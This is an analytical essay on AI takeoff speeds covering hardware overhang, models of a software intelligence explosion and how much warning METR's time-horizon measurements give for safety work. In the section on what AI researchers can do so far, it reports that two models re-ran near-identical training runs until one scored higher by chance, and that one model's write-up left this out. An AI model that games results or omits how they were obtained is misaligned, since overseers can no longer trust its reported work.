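| **Copies were already useful** | AI work grows steadily with hardware and software | AI work can rise up to tenfold at once, about two years of growth if hardware triples yearly |
| **Copies become useful at this moment** | AI work rises from almost nothing as owners switch chips from other tasks | AI work rises from almost nothing to ten times what the same chips could have done before the leap |

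The lower left cell shows that deployment can jump even if algorithms improve smoothly. The chips already exist, so the AI only has to become worth more than whatever they are doing now. In practice, customers and regulators would slow this down, but a laboratory could move much faster with its own research.

All these cases involve running AI models rather than training them, so the jump is in deployment. Frontier capability jumps if a new training method lets a laboratory train a far better model on its existing chips. The relevant overhang is then the training compute one developer can assemble, which is much smaller than the world's total.

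### Chess programs on old computers

Chess lets researchers measure an overhang after the fact. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, using 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) examines how old and slow a computer could be and still do the same with modern software.

The author ran 10,000 simulated games in which Stockfish 8, a strong modern program, played against older programs and against copies of itself that could examine fewer positions. The results showed Stockfish's playing strength at each level of computing power. The author then used old speed tests to match each level to an older computer.

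Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions a second, and an Intel 486 from 1994 could run 70 million. With better software, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him. The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts Stockfish's rating on a typical 1997 PC at about 3000, well above any human player. The author estimates the overhang at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

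Despite this large overhang, AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the ratings of the best chess programs. Programmers found the improvements gradually, and a gain of 100- to 1,000-fold over two decades averages only 26 to 41% a year. The size of an overhang thus limits how much a single discovery could improve performance, but the speed of discovery determines whether progress jumps.

Old hardware also limited which software could run on it. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on an old processor. Some old machines could not have run larger networks. The gap between old and new programs shrank on the slowest computers. The experiment kept memory constant, which makes the oldest machines look better than they were.

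The estimate covers only software that existed in 2020, so the true overhang in 1994 may have been larger. The author doubted that it would exceed a factor of 1,000, because better software can't fully make up for a very slow computer. Chess is also much narrower than the work people want AI to do, and a program for writing software or running experiments may have far more or far less room for improvement.

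### The falling cost of a given score

Similar gains in AI are now arriving much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one extreme case, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months.

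Overhang depends on compute per copy, though, while cost also reflects hardware prices and profit margins. A cheaper chip or a smaller profit margin lowers the cost of a copy without letting existing chips run more copies. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a score was new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, added that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices.

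*The Price of Progress* tries to separate these causes. It looks at open-weight models, which any company with enough chips can offer, so competition should keep margins small. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, it estimates software progress at about 3-fold a year, well below its overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold. Chips alone improve more slowly. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 gives 37 times as much computing power per dollar as its P100 from 2016, or about 1.5-fold improvement a year over nine years.

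If software efficiency improves 3-fold a year, compute needs fall tenfold in about two years. That is fast, but it is the existing trend, not a leap. If hardware also grows 2.6-fold a year, the world could run almost eight times as many copies of a given AI each year as the year before.

The newest abilities start out expensive. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best models has risen 3 to 18 times each year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it tested its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast when the analysis held the cost of running the test constant.

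Recent progress therefore looks more like AI Impacts' opposite case than like a classic overhang. The first systems with a new ability have been expensive, and large numbers of cheap copies have followed within a year or two. An algorithmic leap would break this pattern if it made a new ability possible and cheap at the same time.

### Whether a pause builds an overhang

The overhang argument comes up most often in debates about pausing AI. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates it with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban. When it ends, developers can train with far more compute, so capabilities rise very fast until they return to their old trend. Compared with steady progress, this gives safety researchers less time to work with the most advanced models and society less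 time to adapt to each new level of AI.

The strength of this argument depends mostly on how fast compute grows during the pause. If compute still triples every year, developers have 243 times as much after five years. If the ban cuts growth to 1.4-fold a year, they have only 5.4 times as much. Even in the first case, the pause delays a dangerous ability, but the steps leading up to it then come closer together.

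AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of other technologies for the same pattern, a clear trend followed by a pause imposed from outside and then rapid growth back towards the trend. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get those engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stalled again. Few people spent much money on the record, and developers of a more valuable technology might have adopted jet engines sooner and more gradually.

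The discussion under a copy of the post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* included navies between the world wars as a possible example. The American navy may have had something like an overhang, but the other great powers' navies did not, and a navy's size depends more on international tension than on technology.

Progress in optical cables looks more like the predicted curve, but no outside event caused the pause. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but one generation needed three at once. That generation came late and then brought faster growth. AI Impacts reasonably excludes this case as evidence about bans. It is more relevant to algorithmic leaps, which also depend on missing ideas, and it shows that catch-up growth can happen once the last of several necessary advances is made.

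AI Impacts gives several reasons why overhangs after a ban might be rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. For example, scientists halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict rules a year later. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers, who may not return quickly. AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so a ban would reduce the money available to improve the chips, whereas racing cars had almost no effect on the market for jet engines.

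That last reason is weaker for a narrower pause. If governments stopped only the training of more powerful models, companies would still want chips to run existing ones. The 2026 shortage suggests that this demand alone could pay for a lot of new hardware. Laboratories could also keep improving their algorithms through small experiments, unless the rules covered those too.

The historical search makes a full return to trend after a pause seem less likely, but it includes only a few cases where the key input kept improving nearly as fast as AI chips. AI Impacts still considers a hardware overhang plausible and dangerous, but concludes that people shouldn't treat one as the default result of a pause.

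### Racing to use up the hardware

An older argument, which goes further, is that AI should be developed as fast as possible so that the smartest AI always needs a large share of the world's compute. No breakthrough could then suddenly release thousands of powerful copies, and change would be gradual enough for people to adapt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe and reject this view in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. They add that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used it in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

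Racing can enlarge the overhang because excitement about AI increases spending on chips. Suppose the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year in a race and 1.5-fold otherwise, starting in 2026. By 2030 it would be 46 times its 2026 size with a race and five times without one. If the same algorithmic leap came in 2030 in either case, developers in the race could run about nine times as many copies of the resulting AI. The race would have to bring the leap forward by about 2.3 years to leave no more hardware available than in the slower case. The original argument works better if developers race to improve software while the supply of chips stays fixed.

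Yudkowsky and Soares' main objection is that intelligence probably has thresholds. They again cite the step from chimpanzees to humans, which was too fast for other animals to adapt to. Similarly, an AI that uses much of the world's compute might be just capable enough to find better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards, the world could have thousands of AIs that are smarter than people and think thousands of times faster. Using up today's hardware would not prevent this, because the new algorithms would let the same hardware do more.

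As evidence that AI has room to become more efficient, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who uses about as much as a large light bulb. But a data centre runs many copies of a model at once. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack drawing roughly 120 kilowatts produces 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, which is 3 watts per copy if each copy produces ten tokens a second. Agents with very long inputs use about 120 watts per copy, because such inputs cut output about fortyfold. The comparison with a city therefore greatly exaggerates the gap, though much room for efficiency may remain, since a copy of Kimi is not a substitute for a person.

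They also point out that even if training needs enormous amounts of compute, the training chips can run copies of the model once training ends. Davidson's GPT-4 estimate relied on this. The freed chips matter less for a laboratory that already uses most of its chips to serve customers. If 60% of the chips serve customers and 10% train models, freeing the training chips raises the compute available for running models by only a sixth. A much larger overhang comes from the chips that serve customers, which the laboratory can switch to the new model.

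Their final objection doesn't depend on hardware. Developers still don't know how to make AI reliably care about what they intend, and Yudkowsky and Soares think solving that problem takes many steps, each building on the last. Exposing people to smarter AI as quickly as possible doesn't necessarily speed up those steps. A smoother increase in capability would help only if researchers could learn enough from each new system before the next one arrived.

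## Whether automated research can advance without more hardware

Most algorithmic advances so far have depended on human researchers, and the number of people who can do this work grows slowly. AI systems could remove that limit. More efficient software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can look for further software improvements. If this loop keeps speeding up without new chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

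The stock of chips is growing quickly, but economists hold it fixed in their models to find out whether software alone could drive the acceleration. If it could, a shortage of chips would slow a takeoff much less. The main reason for doubt is that researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips.

### The growth equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, start from an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

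**dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ**

A is algorithmic efficiency, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour. F combines K and L into a single measure of research effort, and θ is a constant. λ is at most 1, and a lower value means that researchers working in parallel interfere with each other more. φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If it is below 1, each percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

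Suppose that AI becomes able to do everything a human researcher does, and that one copy needs c units of compute at an algorithmic efficiency of 1. If the laboratory sets aside K_run units for running AI researchers and also employs H people, then:

L = H + A × K_run ÷ c

Better algorithms therefore add researchers. Putting this into the first equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ−1) × F(K, H + A × K_run ÷ c)^λ

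Growth is explosive if this rate keeps rising as A rises. When φ is below 1, the term A^(φ−1) pulls the rate down, so research effort has to grow fast enough to make up for it. Whether it can depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula with a constant elasticity:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). With K fixed and A growing very large, there are three cases. The last column of the table gives an example with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5.

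| σ | Research effort as A grows | Condition for explosive growth | Growth rate after each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 | Falls by 29% |
| Equal to 1 | Grows as A^(1−γ) | φ + (1−γ) × λ > 1 | Falls by 13% |
| Above 1 | Grows in proportion to A | φ + λ > 1 | Rises by 7% |

Equally difficult research leads to an explosion in one case and a slowdown in the others. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that φ is above 1, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce ever faster progress. So if σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion is unlikely in their model.

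### A ceiling on research effort

A worked example shows how strict the limit can be. Let σ be 0.5, give compute and labour equal weights, and fix compute at 1. The formula then simplifies to:

F = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ K + 0.5 ÷ L)

If a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, more labour shortens only the thinking. With one unit of labour, research effort is 1. Ten units cut the thinking time from 50% to 5% of the original project time, so the project takes 55% as long and research effort rises to only 1.82. Unlimited labour would cut the thinking time to zero and raise research effort to 2.

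The result is very sensitive to σ:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The rows from 0.7 to 1 give similar results with ten times the labour. So a laboratory whose research sped up early in automation would have trouble telling whether the speedup had a ceiling of 5, a ceiling of 32 or no ceiling.

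Under a ceiling, progress also doesn't stay at its new, higher speed. Suppose σ is 0.5, λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, and research effort doubles at once. The growth rate doubles too, but by the time algorithms are four times as efficient, the increasing difficulty of research has brought it back to its original level.

### Two estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. The strength of this response gives σ:

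ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by about 2%. Fitting the equation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, gave a σ of 2.58. If that estimate is right, compute and researchers can easily replace each other, and an explosion is possible as long as φ + λ is above 1.

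But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and those take more compute as training runs grow. Better algorithms don't ease this constraint, because they make the experiments and the frontier runs more efficient in the same proportion. So Whitfill and Wu also estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments in place of compute, and got −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

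The two estimates differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose wages double, the price of a unit of compute halves, and the largest training run needs 100 times as much compute. Relative to wages, compute is four times cheaper, but a frontier experiment is 25 times more expensive. If a company then spends a growing share of its budget on compute, it may be switching to the input that became cheaper, which suggests a high σ, or it may be paying more for an input it can't do without, which suggests a low σ.

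The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. Both estimates could be distorted if the true ratio changed over time, though an error that stayed constant would only change the constant in the equation. This is a particular problem for the lower estimate, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, even when their price did. The staff figures also don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

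### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

Sceptics have also borrowed estimates of σ from other industries. An Epoch AI article cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that a bottleneck of that strength would end a software explosion before algorithms became ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

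Some replies question whether the economic estimates apply to automated research. The estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

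Long-run estimates of σ also tend to be higher than short-run ones, as with energy use in the putty-clay model. Davidson borrows the economist Charles Jones's explanation that people eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs. A factory may take decades to do this, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Another reply is that research is limited by the number of experiments rather than by compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability with the same hardware. This answers the objection unless experiments have to be near the frontier in size, which Davidson doubts, as in the exchange with Josephson. There may also be several routes to better AI, some needing little compute, and researchers can choose whichever is least constrained.

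Economic estimates of σ imply that even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by only 2 to 100 times. Davidson's strongest argument is that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because such researchers could do so much by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping unpromising ones early. This suggests that σ is between about 0.83 and 1.

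These replies are good reasons not to apply a figure from manufacturing to AI, but they don't show that σ is high. The argument about ceilings rests largely on Davidson's judgement and conversations with researchers. In the example above, when labour has grown a thousandfold, research effort is 10 if σ is 0.83 and 32 if σ is 1, though Davidson thinks the choice between these values matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

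Davidson's fairly cautious estimate for Forethought is a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of the effect in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their scenario starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Compute stays constant, and the company never pauses for people to check what is going on.

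They assume a σ of 1, so their equation is the middle case of Whitfill and Wu's. If software is at level S, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λα−β). Here α is the weight on labour and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each doubling of software changes the time that the next one takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − λα)

Doublings get shorter if r = λα ÷ β is above 1. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and think there is about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial boost. They put that boost at 2 to 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of 8. They assume that software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits, and that r declines along the way.

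Running the model many times with values drawn from these ranges gave the following chances:

| Amount of ordinary AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

"Ordinary progress" here includes the gains from growing compute. Because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of ordinary progress on fixed hardware would require six years' worth of software improvements. ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2. Davidson and Houlden think AI could not make thirty years of progress in one year without a major change in how it works.

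At the median, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold boost. If λα is 0.3, an illustrative value, and r is 1.2, then β is 0.25 and each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last. After a thousandfold improvement in software, progress would be only about 40% faster than when the loop began. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how useful the 900-fold increase in labour would be, and so on σ. With equal weights and λ equal to 1, that increase would speed research up 30-fold if σ is 1 but only twofold if σ is 0.5, figures that almost match the two ends of the range for the boost.

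Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. Their model also extends smooth trends, so it can't represent a new paradigm that suddenly makes progress much easier or an old one that stops working.

### Gains that need more compute

All these forecasts rely on past rates of algorithmic progress, from a period when training compute was growing quickly. If much of that progress came from ideas that work better at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, it would have been slower on fixed hardware.

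Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If training compute, T, is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing. AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms without producing a better model. If the laboratory then doubled its training compute and already had algorithms good enough to use it, capability would quadruple to 40,000. This would be the reverse of a hardware overhang, because the algorithms would have accumulated before the hardware needed to use them.

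A less extreme case could still change the forecast. Estimates of r compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. If half of the past growth in efficiency, on a log scale, came from old ideas working better on larger runs, Davidson and Houlden's median r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the loop would slow down instead of speeding up.

However, researchers may have found so many ideas that need large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. Ideas that suit next year's chips are more valuable to a company about to buy them. AI researchers restricted to fixed hardware would have a reason to look for ideas that work at smaller scale, as academic laboratories with little compute already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues think fast self-improvement may still be feasible for this reason, but nobody knows how many such ideas there are.

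### When acceleration sustains itself

Instead of choosing a formula for research effort, Cunningham and colleagues measure how strongly each step of the loop responds to the one before. An elasticity in their sense is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. If C is AI capability and "discovery" is the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

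**(response of discovery to A) + (response of discovery to C) × (response of C to A) > 1**

Suppose a 1% rise in A directly raises discovery by 0.5%. It also raises capability by 0.5%, which adds another 0.3% to discovery, since each 1% of capability raises discovery by 0.6%. The total is 0.8%, so discovery grows more slowly than A and A's growth rate falls. If AI then becomes twice as useful for research, the total rises to 1.1% and progress accelerates with no other change.

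These responses can weaken, so the condition may hold only for a while. Suppose a training run has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that part, total compute can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which ends unless AI learns to improve the other part too. AI progress might also accelerate on tasks with checkable answers but not in the broader abilities that most of the economy depends on.

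To compare the condition with data, they rearrange it into a product of three terms that must be greater than 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency)

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests a return to research of about 1. Ten times the compute adds about 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). With these values, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15% for automated research to keep up its pace without more hardware.

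Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of about 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each extra point has been growing.

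That result depends on how fast algorithms improve. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, slightly below the 9% gain. If AI made engineers only twice as productive, the gain would be 4% a point, below both thresholds. Research inputs may also be growing faster now, which would lower the return to research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally rose 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration or show that one has begun.

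Evidence from inside the laboratories would help, but little of it is public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Fast progress without amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by treating the loop like an epidemic. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Research amplifies itself if each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI:

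**reproduction number = a × χ ÷ h**

Here a is how much one unit of AI capability adds to research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and h is the rate at which research gets harder. (Burtsev writes h as σ, but it is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution.) With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and h = 2, aχ/h is 0.75 and improvements fade. If the laboratory gets better at checking AI-written research and χ rises to 0.8, the ratio becomes 1.2, even though the AI is no more capable.

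Progress can be fast without amplifying itself. Adding people or chips speeds everything up, including how quickly research gets harder, and in the simplest version of the model it leaves the reproduction number unchanged. The faster growth of METR's time horizons is therefore weak evidence that a self-amplifying loop has started. A loop that has just crossed the threshold for self-amplification may also be too slow at first for anyone to notice.

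The time between generations of AI also limits the speed of amplification. However much research a laboratory does, an improvement can't grow by more than a factor of the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, an initial improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double. The laboratory would have to shorten its cycle or raise the reproduction number to go faster.

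Several laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none could alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.8, and each improvement at one also produces an improvement 0.3 times as large at the other. If both improve by one unit, each then gains another 0.8 from its own work and 0.3 from its rival's, for a total of 1.1.

In Burtsev's simulations, the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence shrinks as the feedback gets stronger, from 72 years with no feedback to 12 years with a reproduction number that briefly exceeds 1, and to under six months in the strongest case. These figures aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate different kinds of takeoff and nobody has measured a, χ or h.

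### What AI researchers can do so far

The models assume AI that can do all of a researcher's job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's direct test of one important part of that job, inventing a new method. The test used a recent technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced it. Each had to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing one, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

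GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% (Owen's full report of the same name, 2026), which is no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, despite writing in their working notes that this would inflate their results. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs. In Burtsev's terms, such behaviour lowers χ, because people have to check every result before they can build on it.

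Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorised in training. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. These results are weak evidence of whether either model can invent something new, but they suggest that carrying out a known idea was still difficult.

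The test covers only one human invention, and both models that hadn't seen it are several months old. AI does better when the goal is clear and the methods already exist. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, on its own after a fairly vague request. But easy gains may run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found easy improvements at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding more.

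### Fast and still smooth

If AI does become good enough, the takeoff could be both fast and smooth, because the growth rate in all of these models changes gradually as the software improves. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year, and each later doubling takes either 10% or 5% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would raise efficiency about a thousandfold.

| Thousandfold gain | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 5% shorter |
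|---|---|---|
| First | 6.5 years | 8.0 years |
| Second | 2.3 years | 4.8 years |
| Third | 9.5 months | 2.9 years |
| Fourth | 3.3 months | 1.7 years |

Neither path contains a jump, but forecasting either one requires knowing the right percentage. The first three doublings take 32.5 months on the faster path and 34.2 months on the slower one, a difference far too small to detect with current measures of algorithmic efficiency. But the faster path reaches its fourth thousandfold gain in about ten years, while the slower one takes more than seventeen.

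Automation itself could happen more suddenly. Suppose AI does 90% of the thinking in a research project 100 times as fast as people, who still do the rest. All the thinking together then takes 10.9% as long as before, so it is about nine times as fast. If a new AI system can do the remaining 10% at the same speed as the rest, the thinking immediately becomes 100 times as fast as it was with people alone. Davidson and Houlden's main model starts with a jump like this, but they reached similar conclusions in a version where automation is gradual.

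Scarce compute would cancel much of the effect of this jump in labour. With σ at 0.5 and compute fixed, increasing labour from nine to 100 times the baseline raises research effort by only 10%. With σ at 1 and equal weights, the same increase more than triples research effort. In either case, research suddenly speeds up, so capability starts to rise faster from that day but doesn't jump to a new level.

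A jump in capability would still need a single large advance, whether a person or an AI finds it. Burtsev's model allows for such breakthroughs, which open up new research and can restart amplification that has died out. But fast automated research also makes any one advance smaller relative to the trend. When algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress. If automated researchers sped up that progress eightfold, the same gain would equal about three months of progress and would no longer count as a leap.

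## How much time each case leaves for safety work

Preparation time is the time between a usable warning that a dangerous AI capability is coming and the capability's arrival. A warning is usable only once somebody has noticed it, and people then have to agree on what it means before they act:

**preparation time = time from the first measurable sign to arrival − time to detect the sign**

**time left to act = preparation time − time to agree**

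Suppose the first sign of a dangerous ability appears twelve months before the ability itself. Testers notice the sign after three months, and the developer and its regulator then argue for five more about whether it is real. That leaves only four of the nine months after detection to act. If the right response is a law that takes eighteen months to pass, work on it would have had to start six months before the first sign appeared.

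### The arithmetic of a warning

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Two formulas turn that rate into warning time:

**rise between two tests = 2^(months between tests ÷ 3.6)**

**months of warning removed by a jump = 3.6 × log₂(size of the jump)**

Researchers who test every six months can miss a 3.2-fold rise between tests, while testing every month limits the rise they can miss to 21%. A sudden eightfold jump is three doublings at once, so it removes 10.8 months of expected warning.

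Suppose a government decides that AI becomes dangerous at a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. It plans to start preparing when AI reaches 27 hours, the longest horizon METR found. Both thresholds are invented for the example. The table compares METR's latest doubling time with the seven months it found for 2019 to 2025.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
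| Time from 27 to 167 hours | 18.4 months | 9.5 months |
| Time left if a six-monthly test has just missed the signal | 12.4 months | 3.5 months |
| Largest rise between six-monthly tests | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Warning removed by an eightfold jump | 21 months | 10.8 months |

An eightfold jump is slightly more than enough to eliminate the warning time on either trend. If the jump started from a horizon of 21 hours, AI would pass both the signal and the danger level on the same day.

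Few algorithmic leaps would be large enough to lengthen the time horizon eightfold. In Whitfill and colleagues' forecasting model, that would take roughly a hundredfold gain in effective compute. A tenfold gain lengthens the horizon only 2.8-fold, which would remove about five and a half months of warning. But time horizons grew much faster in 2026 than this implies, so a leap may now lengthen them by more than the model predicts.

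### What a time horizon does and doesn't measure

A 50% time horizon of two hours means that an AI succeeds, on average, half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The success rate also varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

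The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can usually score them. The people who set the human times were skilled but new to each task, like freelancers on their first day, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in an experienced employee's job. AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole. In November, METR tested whether AI models could design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

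A time horizon therefore measures general progress on checkable technical work. Evaluators need separate tests to find out whether a model could help build a biological weapon or would try to escape its owner's control, and the time horizon mostly helps them decide when to run those tests.

The measurements are also least certain for the strongest models. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its older set of tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in that set lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the November doubling time, that interval covers thirteen months of progress, which is longer than the warning time in the example.

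The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress. Equal multiples may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

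These errors make it hard to recognise a warning. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. METR soon put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than double the previous record, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But METR's longest horizon in November was 27 hours, close to the January forecast. METR had changed its tasks since then, so nobody can tell whether the January forecast or the March correction was better. An eightfold jump would stand out in data like these, but a twofold jump might not, even though it would remove 3.6 months of warning.

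### Four cases

The durations in this table are rough judgements. They draw on construction times, the length of training runs and the models of automated research.

| Case | What gives warning | Who sees it | How long the warning lasts | Preparations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth limited by compute | Building sites, power supplies and chip orders | Anyone who looks, including governments | 1–3 years for a very large site | New laws, chip tracking, safety research on each generation of models |
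| Scale-dependent gains that follow compute | The same construction, plus experiments at several sizes | Outsiders see the sites, but only laboratories see how fast the gain grows | Often years, if compute grows steadily | Reporting of scaling results, and tests planned before each larger run |
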